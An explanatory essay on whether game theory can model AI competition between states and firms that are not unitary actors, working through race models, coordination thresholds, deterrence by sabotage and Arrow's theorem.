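# Can game theory model AI competition between states and firms that are not unitary actors?

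## What does it mean to treat a country or a company as one player?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern established the field with a book in 1944. By the early 1950s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear arsenals, theorists were studying the small two-player games that people still use to discuss arms races. Researchers now apply the same games to competition over artificial intelligence. The competitors are states, chiefly the United States and China, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has to choose between developing AI as fast as possible (racing) and holding development to a speed that safety work can match (pacing).

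Most of these applications treat every competitor as a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with one consistent set of preferences. This assumption is false. The United States includes a president, Congress, courts, agencies, companies and voters, and OpenAI includes executives, researchers, a board and investors. But false assumptions are often harmless, and whether this one is depends on how much a model's conclusion would change without it.

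### Games, payoffs and equilibria

*Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne 2004) defines a game by its players, the actions available to each player, and how each player ranks every possible combination of the players' actions. A player is whoever chooses. A strategy is a complete plan for choosing, and in a game with a single move it is just that move. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. In the simplest games only the order of the payoffs matters, so 3, 2 and 1 mean the same as 100, 0 and −2.

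Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Each would most like to race while the other paces. Next best is for both to pace, then for both to race, and the worst outcome is to pace alone. With Osborne's numbers, and A's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

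If B paces, A gets 3 from racing and 2 from pacing. If B races, A gets 1 from racing and 0 from pacing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if both paced. Mutual racing is also the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains that promises don't solve the problem when nobody can enforce them. Letting B see A's move first doesn't help either, because B would still do better by racing after watching A pace, and A can foresee that.

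Osborne fits the same structure to two firms setting prices. If both charge a high price, each earns $1,000. A firm that undercuts the other earns $1,200 and leaves its rival with a $200 loss, and if both go low each earns $600. The ranking is the same, so the game is the same. He fits it to a nuclear arms race too, with a warning attached. A country that would rather not build bombs so long as its rival has none is in a different game, for which he gives these numbers:

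| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Pacing is now the best reply to pacing, and racing is still the best reply to racing. Neither strategy is dominant, and there are two Nash equilibria, of which both players prefer the one where they both pace. This kind of coordination game is known as a stag hunt or trust game. A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If the payoffs measure strength of preference as well as order, and A thinks B will pace with probability *p*, then pacing gives A an average of 3*p* and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Pacing is therefore better for A if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, pacing gives 2*p* and racing gives 2*p* + 1, so racing is better for A however likely B is to pace.

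Much of the argument about AI races is over which of these tables applies. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that artificial superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational actors who put survival first. They argue that a race would then raise the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy, and that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Popular versions of the argument are less precise about who the players are. The 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that when people say "they" will build it if we don't, "they" could be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. People who disagree about the payoffs mostly assume, without discussing it, that one player chooses the row and another chooses the column.

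### What "rational" requires

Rationality in game theory is a weak requirement. In *An introduction to game theory*, Osborne (2002) assumes that a decision-maker's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it prefers one or is indifferent between them. Preferences must also be transitive, so an actor that prefers pacing to racing, and racing to stopping, must prefer pacing to stopping. The actor then chooses the best option available, which in a game means the best response to what it believes the others will do.

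Without transitivity, an actor may have no best option. If an actor with the preferences just given also preferred stopping to pacing, it would always prefer some other option to the one it had picked. Groups that vote can have circular preferences like these even when every member is consistent, a problem that Arrow's theorem addresses. An actor's choices must also stay consistent when the set of options changes. A government that always picks pacing over racing when those are the only options, but picks racing when a treaty is added as a third, fails Osborne's test, whatever it wants.

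None of this requires selfishness. In one of Osborne's exercises, a person with rational preferences values one unit of her own income as much as two units of someone else's. She is therefore indifferent between having 3 while the other person has nothing and having 1 while the other has 4, and she prefers both to having 2 while the other has 1.

A player can be rational without having good judgement or good luck. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita notes in *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models* that people can choose rationally at every step and still end up with the outcome they like least. He adds that examining every alternative would itself be irrational when the likely benefit doesn't justify the effort. For example, a country may be acting rationally even if it races because its intelligence service wrongly reported a secret programme abroad.

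Nash equilibrium also requires the players' beliefs about each other to be correct. Osborne justifies this by experience. He imagines large populations of decision-makers who have played the game many times against ever-changing opponents, and so know what a typical opponent does. That roughly describes shops and their customers, but not two governments deciding once whether to build superintelligence. Their lack of experience hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever each believes about the other. It matters a great deal in the coordination game, where the best choice depends on that belief.

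Treating a country as a player also raises the question of where its beliefs and preferences are. One tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to the economist Paul Samuelson, counts anything as an agent if its choices are consistent enough to describe as maximising something, whether it is "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country". On this view, nobody inside the country has to be calculating. Other theorists take game theory as an account of actual strategic reasoning, so they need somebody in the country to do the reasoning. Samuelson's approach works well for describing a long record of past choices. It is less useful for modelling an AI race, because the modeller has no such record and has to specify in advance what "China" wants.

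### Three assumptions that come apart

People often conflate three claims about a state or a firm: that it is unitary, that it is rational, and that the analyst knows its goal, which is usually security for states and profit for firms. Game Theory 101's *The Unitary Actor Assumption*, a teaching page on models of war, separates the first claim from the others. It treats the state as a single entity maximising a broadly defined national interest, and so excludes political splits between leaders and citizens. Bueno de Mesquita insists that rationality neither requires a unitary state nor rules one out. It also doesn't determine the goal, which might be security, wealth, survival in office or a place in heaven.

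For example, suppose a country's rival in the coordination game has credibly offered to pace. If the country is unitary and rational and seeks security, it accepts, because its payoff is 3 if it accepts and 2 if it refuses.

Now suppose the country is divided, but everyone in it is rational and their goals are known. The president wants re-election, the defence ministry wants security, and the leading AI company wants profit. If the president needs the company's support more than the credit for a treaty, the country races instead of signing one.

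Or suppose a single ruler cares only about security but throws away reports of the rival's good conduct because he dislikes the official who brings them. The country races again, this time because its ruler handles evidence irrationally.

Finally, suppose the single ruler is consistent and well informed, and the analyst is wrong only about the ruler's goal, which is the prestige of getting there first. The ruler now prefers racing alone to pacing together, so the 3 and the 2 change places in that ruler's payoffs. Racing becomes dominant, which puts the ruler in the position of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

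These countries look the same from abroad. But a subsidy to the AI company might reverse the divided country's choice, and it would be wasted on either of the rulers. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) wrote that apparent irrationality sometimes only reflects a collective decision by people with different values, whose organisation and communications do not make them act "like a single entity".

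Bueno de Mesquita suggests John Kennedy in 1962 as a real case of division among rational people. On this account, Kennedy risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba rather than risk impeachment for doing nothing, although he knew that the missiles did not appreciably alter the strategic situation. The political scientist Graham Allison drew his alternatives to the unitary state from the same crisis. Bueno de Mesquita's reading of Kennedy is harsh, but its logic is sound, because a choice can be good for the leader and bad for the country without anybody having reasoned badly. The interests of leader and country can also differ over one of the risks that Katzke and Futerman list, the undermining of liberal democracy. It harms the United States if the country is treated as one player, but it less obviously harms an official whose own power would grow.

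### Where the assumption came from

Schelling defended the assumption of rational behaviour as productive because it let analysts put themselves in the participants' place and work out what a consistent actor would do. He acknowledged that the results might be a good approximation or a caricature, and recommended using them as a benchmark. He also explained deterrence between nations through comparisons with drivers at a crossing, parents and small children, and rival gangs, which make it natural to picture a state as a person.

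Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave the unitary state a central place in the academic study of international relations. Adambrown.info's reading notes on the book, *Waltz theory of international politics*, summarise its starting point: states are unitary actors who seek at least their own preservation and at most universal domination. Waltz did not assume that states are rational. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, quotes him as saying, "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality." Waltz relied instead on selection by the international system, which punishes states that behave foolishly and rewards those that don't. States often do behave foolishly, frequently because domestic politics gets in the way. Readers commonly but wrongly add rationality to Waltz's assumptions, as the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Rationality and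 Nuclear Weapons* does when it describes his states as "unitary, rational actors".

Because Waltz did not assume that states are rational, he limited his theory to broad outcomes, such as the way balances of power keep forming, and left the behaviour of particular states to a separate theory of foreign policy. Mearsheimer doubts that even this works, because the great powers' behaviour largely determines the outcomes. The difficulty is worse for AI, because models of an AI race have to predict whether a given state will race or pace, and selection needs time and repetition. If the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, as Katzke and Futerman assume, there may be no later rounds in which states could learn from the result. A modeller who wants to predict the race therefore has to assume that states are rational, and cannot cite Waltz in support.

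Bueno de Mesquita traces the habit of treating a country as one player further back, to the history of European monarchies. Realists, Waltz's school, drew their core ideas from these monarchies, where equating the ruler's wishes with the national interest was fairly reasonable. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this assumption is a poor fit for democracies and for autocracies with rigged elections, which are the common forms of government today.

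The idea of a company as one player comes from economics textbooks. In the standard theory of the firm, Osborne writes, the firm prefers one action to another if and only if it yields a higher profit. This rule makes all three assumptions: there is one chooser, its goal is profit, and its preferences are complete and transitive because profits are numbers, which can always be ranked. States have no equivalent of the profit figure, so someone has to judge whether a treaty with weak inspections is more or less "secure" than a narrow lead in an arms race, and officials in the same government may disagree.

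### The modeller chooses the players

Game theory has no rule for whether the player should be the country, the president or the voter. A player, the basic entity of every model, may be an individual or a group of individuals making a decision, according to *A course in game theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994). Schelling was even willing, for some purposes, to treat one neurotic person as two rational entities who reach joint decisions by a somewhat haphazard vote. The modeller therefore chooses the number of players, and the choice is good if it serves the model's purpose. Osborne compares models to maps, because assuming a flat earth works for finding the shortest route from Florence to Venice but not from Beijing to Havana.

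Game Theory 101 gives a reasonable defence of treating a country as one player. It argues that divisions between leaders and citizens exist alongside the problems between states, so a student can set the divisions aside and study the problems between states first. This works when the divisions only complicate the answer, but sometimes they reverse it, as the standard argument that war is wasteful shows.

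Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting whether or not it won. War is then worth 30 to each side, and both are better off with any peaceful division that gives each more than 30. Bueno de Mesquita points out that this argument tacitly equates the citizens' welfare with that of the people who decide on war. If the citizens on both sides bear all the losses from fighting, war is worth 50 to each leader. If one leader would also gain the equivalent of 10 from looking tough at home, that leader will accept no less than 60 and the other no less than 50, but there is only 100 to divide. The leaders therefore fight a war that both populations would have given something up to avoid. This war could not occur in a model with one player per country, full information and enforceable agreements.

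## What do AI race models conclude when each side is one player?

Most formal models of the AI race treat each side as one player, which may stand for a team, a company or a country. They therefore leave out any race that benefits a country's leader but harms the country. Their conclusions still differ on whether rivals can avoid racing, mostly because the models use different assumptions about how harmful a catastrophe would be and what each side can observe about the other.

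### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model in which the players are teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team could be a laboratory, a company or a country.

Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, and for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

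Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If *n* teams all choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also loses ε/*n*, because its AI is more likely to fail if it would have won anyway. These effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and if µ is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution. The race is therefore safer when skill matters more relative to cutting corners (higher µ), and more dangerous when there are more teams (higher *n*) or they dislike each other more (higher *e*).

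Information makes the race more dangerous too, which surprised the authors. With µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 23% | 67% |

When every team's skill is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ. The second-place team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. To deter this, the leader cuts its safety level to Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that didn't know the race was close would have chosen a higher safety level.

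Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If skill matters much more (µ = 10) and each team knows only its own skill level, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only unskilled teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be unskilled.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge into joint projects. In the model this works by definition, because a merged team has one skill level and one safety level, but real organisations may still disagree about safety after they merge. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn have since added market structure to this kind of race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a repeated race on human participants.

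### Countries that accelerate or hold back

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat countries, rather than teams, as the players. They work at RAND, an American research organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pace, which means developing AI at a baseline speed, or to race, which means going faster and giving less priority to managing risks. The country that gets AGI first gains *A*, and the other gains *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that paces comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose *c*, which covers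 dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

If the rival paces, pacing gives a country 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*, and racing gives it (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Racing is therefore better if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

A country's expected gain from racing is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing. It bears a loss, *c*, if either country races. If the rival races, the country bears *c* whatever it does, so racing is always better. If the rival paces, racing is better only when the gain exceeds *c*. When it does, racing is dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma because both countries would prefer mutual pacing. When *c* exceeds the gain, the game is a coordination game in which mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria.

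Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3. The left side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the game changes from one kind to the other when *c* passes 1.6. A country's payoffs on either side of that threshold are:

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 6 | 6 |
| It races and the rival paces | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| It paces and the rival races | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |

The threshold is low compared with the prize of 10 because racing only raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%. If a country that paced alone had a 10% chance of coming first, the threshold would double to 3.2. If the loser got 6 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner shared the technology, the threshold would halve to 0.8. *c* can also be read as a probability times a loss. If racing adds a 10% chance of catastrophe, *c* exceeds 1.6 when the loss from the catastrophe is greater than 16.

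The result depends heavily on the assumption that two racing countries create no more risk than one. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work might change. If the second racer added more than 1.6 to the cost, a country would do better to pace even while its rival raced.

They also extend the game over many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, and the countries then collect returns from ordinary AI progress: *C* each if both are pacing, and *F* for a country that races alone. If each country picks one strategy and keeps to it, mutual pacing is an equilibrium when

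((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

With *c* = 1, the square bracket is 0.6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is about 0.07, so the payoff per round from pacing before AGI arrives needs to be only slightly higher than the payoff from racing. If the chance is 50%, it needs to be 0.6 higher. But racing may well have the higher payoff during this period, for example if customers pay extra for the most capable model. *C* − *F* is then negative, and mutual pacing is not an equilibrium when *c* = 1, however distant AGI is.

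Countries can also base their choices on earlier rounds, for instance by pacing until the rival races and then racing for good. The threat of permanent racing can sustain pacing if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the interim returns are higher when both pace than when both race. It works only if each country can detect that the other has started racing.

The paper explicitly treats each country as one player. It sets aside firms' tactics and states that "we assume that countries guide these choices". In the one-shot version, governments set national priorities and companies follow them.

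### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present this view as a payoff table in which racing is the dominant strategy for both sides, and then reject it. They argue that racing increases several kinds of risk and that its benefits may be smaller than people think. In RAND's terms, more risk raises *c* and a smaller benefit from winning lowers *A* − *B*. Either change makes the game more like a coordination game, which is how Katzke and Futerman had already classified it.

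They also argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race. This can matter only if the rival sees the country's choice and responds to it. With Osborne's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by pacing if that raises the chance of the rival pacing by more than 50 percentage points. But a rival who moves last in that game always races, so the argument works only if there are further rounds in which the rival can lose something by racing, or if the rival's own payoffs are those of a coordination game.

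So rivalry alone does not make the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. That depends on whether *c* exceeds a threshold, and nobody has measured *c*. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries assess the risks identically. If they don't, one optimistic government is enough to start a race. Suppose the United States puts *c* at 3 and China puts it at 1. Racing is then dominant for China. The United States would prefer mutual pacing, but its best reply to a racing China is to race, so both countries race.

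### How bad a catastrophe would make states pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a moratorium on artificial superintelligence to serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, two states each choose either to pause, which is safe, or to race, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

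A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, so when *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*, which can exceed 1 and is not the *C* in RAND's model. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the states and on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. The higher σ is, the less likely the leading state is to win.

Take two equally capable states, with *W* = 1, a safety level of 0.85 when racing, and σ = 0.1. If the rival pauses, pausing gives a state an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. Racing raises its chance of winning to about 82%, and its average payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). The two are equal when *C* is about 1.6. (RAND's threshold in the example above is also 1.6, but that is a coincidence, since the units are different.)

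If the rival races, a state that pauses wins only 18% of the time and still faces a 12% chance of catastrophe from its rival's AI. If it races too, it wins half the time and the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%. Pausing alone therefore greatly reduces the state's chance of winning but lowers the risk of catastrophe by less than 3 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.9.

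These thresholds separate what Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In this example, both states race when *C* is below 1.6 (Preemption). When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9 (Trust), each state wants to do what the other does, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. When *C* is above 8.9 (Safe Harmony), each state pauses whatever the other does.

The remaining world, Subversion, arises only if one state is ahead. Suppose its lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. The leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and 62% of the time if it paused and the laggard raced. The formulas imply that for *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it has little to gain from more speed, and the laggard races because it would otherwise have almost no chance of winning.

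The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. Between equal states, lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 instead reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

According to the paper, there is limited room for a moratorium at present, but states increasingly recognise the danger. The evidence it cites includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and government actions such as the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But *C* in the model is a state's estimate, while a poll measures what citizens think and an open letter shows what its signatories think. Polls and letters are therefore relevant to the model only if the state somehow comes to share those opinions.

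The paper raises a version of this problem under the heading "Nested games". It acknowledges that it treats nations as rational actors, although policy results from the actions of many people within each nation, who are playing games of their own. For example, a ruling American party wants to keep the presidency at elections held every four years, which may favour short-term policies that conflict with what would be rational for the nation in the long term. The paper leaves this problem to future work, so the four worlds describe states without elections.

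### Firms that can change speed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing frontier AI so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms supported him. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-maximising firms would do this without government intervention. They model two firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

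Each firm can change its development speed at any moment, between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), instead of choosing once. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, there is a constant possibility of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever, and this possibility does not shrink as the gap between capability and safety grows. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

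Fudenberg and Koh study two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the firms advance together at speed *g* when they are level with each other and with safety research. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it.

Since the danger can grow during a race, the effective hazard summarises it in one number. This is the constant rate of disaster at which an endless race that starts from the safe level would be worth as much as it is under the actual risks. The results below use α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

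- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between 0.5 and (1 − *g*)α = 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and endless racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in each firm's profits when both race rather than pace. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Neither firm wants the cooperative outcome, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing may still be terrible for everyone else, since these firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to pace.

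The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth without getting its rival to slow down in return. Above that cutoff, the danger is so great that a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the paper's example of the middle region, the effective hazard is 0.9. Per unit of current profit, two level firms each get 0.40 if both pace forever and about 0.345 if both race forever. But a leader whose rival always races gets 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by waiting for the rival to catch up. The leader therefore races for a gain of about 1.5%, although mutual pacing would be worth 16% more than mutual racing.

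Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing, but secrecy works against it. Suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to generate profit and risk, only when it deploys a model after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. Even if the rival then races for ever, the first firm keeps that lead and the extra profit from it. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible however short the lag, and above the upper cutoff it survives any lag. Between the cutoffs, if the danger never rises too high, pacing is possible only up to a maximum lag. With the same growth rates, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the maximum is about 0.6 units of time. The units are arbitrary, so we can't infer how many months of secrecy real firms could tolerate.

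Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that assesses frontier AI models, could work inside the firms and reveal progress before deployment. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information is dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once. Those teams can learn how close the race is, but they have no later chance to punish a rival for cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, a firm paces itself because it expects its rival to notice if it doesn't.

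### Doubts about whether the rival would ever stop

Rivals may also doubt each other's rationality. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and studies firms that can stop developing but cannot start again.

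If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race always ends if the danger eventually outweighs what a firm could gain by going on alone. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too. In a second version of the model, each firm might instead be a "crazy" type that never stops, and a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. When the race is so dangerous that a rational firm would stop at once if its rival did, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational.

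With one set of illustrative numbers, including an average delay of two time units, the formulas give two thresholds for the chance each firm assigns to its rival being rational, at about 9% and 17%. Below 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. Between 9% and 17%, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, endless racing becomes less likely as that chance rises, and at 50% the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

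The boundaries are low because, with these numbers, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. With a smaller benefit, firms would need more trust. Faster news doesn't always help. It makes a firm that stops first more confident that a rational rival will soon follow, but it also means a firm loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If firms put the chance of a rational rival at about 8%, immediate stopping ceases to be an equilibrium when the average delay falls below 2.3 units of time, and becomes attractive again only below about 0.6.

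This result can also matter when a rival is divided rather than irrational. If a government sincerely wants to stop but its companies carry on in secret, the country looks from abroad just like a player that never stops. Schelling remarked that apparent irrationality may come from a group's failure to act like a single entity. A country that knows its rival is divided may have as little reason to stop first as one that thinks its rival is irrational.

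### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds another option, attacking the rival's project. It argues that a state's bid for AI dominance endangers every other state, whether the bid succeeds or the state loses control of its AI. The others therefore have reason to stop it, by means ranging from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. Since every state can expect this response, none dares to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and suggests that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

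In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. Suppose sabotage cuts the racer's payoff from 3 to 1. If it happens with probability *q*, racing alone yields 3 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the 2 from mutual pacing once *q* is above one half. The threat also has to be believable. A state that does nothing while its rival pulls ahead gets 0, so it will carry out the sabotage only if it expects more than 0 after any retaliation. That is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate in advance how they would escalate, and to make data centres more transparent.

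*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result for the United States and China. In its one-shot game, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Both countries carry out sabotage instead of only threatening it to keep the peace. In later versions of the game, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make matters worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root includes accumulating risks such as misuse and misaligned AI.

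The argument for deterrence rests on a realist premise about states. Hendrycks and colleagues write that, with no central authority above them, "states prioritize their own strength to ensure their own security". The argument also assumes that threatening a state will stop the AI projects inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that several projects aiming at superintelligence are already under way, and that many of the world's most powerful corporations are paying for them. A threat against the United States will stop an American company's training run only if the government understands the threat, wants to give in to it, and can make the company obey. Nuclear deterrence did not have this problem, because the governments that received the threats also controlled the missiles.

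### What follows if the premise holds

If each side is one player, these models show that rivalry alone doesn't rule out restraint. Two selfish states or firms can both hold back without trusting each other's good intentions, provided that a catastrophe would be bad enough for them and each expects the other to hold back too. Better verification may then be enough to turn a race into a stable pause. The models don't show which equilibrium the players will reach when there are two, or whether the harm from a real catastrophe would be large enough to make restraint possible.

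Each result also requires the player to be able to do certain things:

| Model | One player is | What the player must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A team | Choose one safety level for the whole project |
| Abraham and colleagues | A country | Set a pace that its companies follow |
| Roussel and colleagues | A state | Form one estimate of the danger and halt every developer |
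| Fudenberg and Koh | A firm | Weigh all future profits and adjust its speed at any moment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A state | Stop a project when a rival threatens it |

In the RAND example, changing who makes the decision can change the equilibrium. Suppose that a catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by 3, well above the threshold of 1.6, so that mutual pacing is an equilibrium between the countries. Now suppose that a company in each country decides, and that it receives the full benefits of 10 or 2 but bears only a third of the loss, so its *c* is 1. Racing is now dominant for both companies, and each country ends up with 3 when it could have had 6. An analyst who knew each country's payoffs exactly but treated each country as the player would have wrongly concluded that a stable agreement was available.

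## When can a group be treated as one rational player?

In that example, each country had definite payoffs, but the analyst wrongly assumed that the country based its decisions on them. Some groups have no consistent payoffs, even when every member is rational, because combining the members' views can produce contradictions that no member holds.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose three factions in a legislature are choosing between three AI policies: letting companies race, requiring them to get a licence before training their largest models, and pausing that training. No faction has a majority, so any two can outvote the third.

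| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Race | Licence | Pause |
| Oversight | Licence | Pause | Race |
| Halt | Pause | Race | Licence |

Each ranking makes sense. Growth wants as few restrictions as possible. Oversight wants the state to control development and would rather stop it than leave it uncontrolled. Halt wants a pause and ranks licences last because it thinks they would protect the biggest companies without making AI safer.

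Suppose the factions vote on two policies at a time. Race beats licence because Growth and Halt prefer it, and licence beats pause because Growth and Oversight prefer it. If the country were one rational player, race would also have to beat pause. But pause beats race because Oversight and Halt prefer it, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

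No payoffs can represent these preferences, because race would need a higher number than licence, licence a higher number than pause, and pause a higher number than race. Any payoff table will get at least one of the three majority preferences wrong.

The country can still make decisions, but the outcome depends on the order of the votes. If the legislature first votes between race and licence, race wins and then loses to pause. If it starts with licence against pause, race wins in the end, and if it starts with pause against race, licence does. The policy left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can get any of the three. A foreign government that knew every faction's preferences, but not the agenda, couldn't predict the result. It couldn't count on the result lasting either, because two of the three factions would always vote to replace the winner with another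 policy.

Cycles require a particular pattern of disagreement. If no faction is indifferent between any two policies, three factions can rank three policies in 216 ways (6 × 6 × 6), and only 12 of these produce a cycle. That is about 6% if every combination is equally likely, but real factions don't choose their rankings at random, so this figure is only a rough guide.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

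Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting, and some other method would do better. The economist Kenneth Arrow examined this possibility in 1951. He considered every method of turning the members' rankings into a group ranking, and asked which of them meet five conditions:

- The method works whatever rankings the members have (unrestricted domain).
- The result is always a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
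- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group (weak Pareto).
- There is no member whose strict preferences always match the group's (non-dictatorship).
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no method meets all five.

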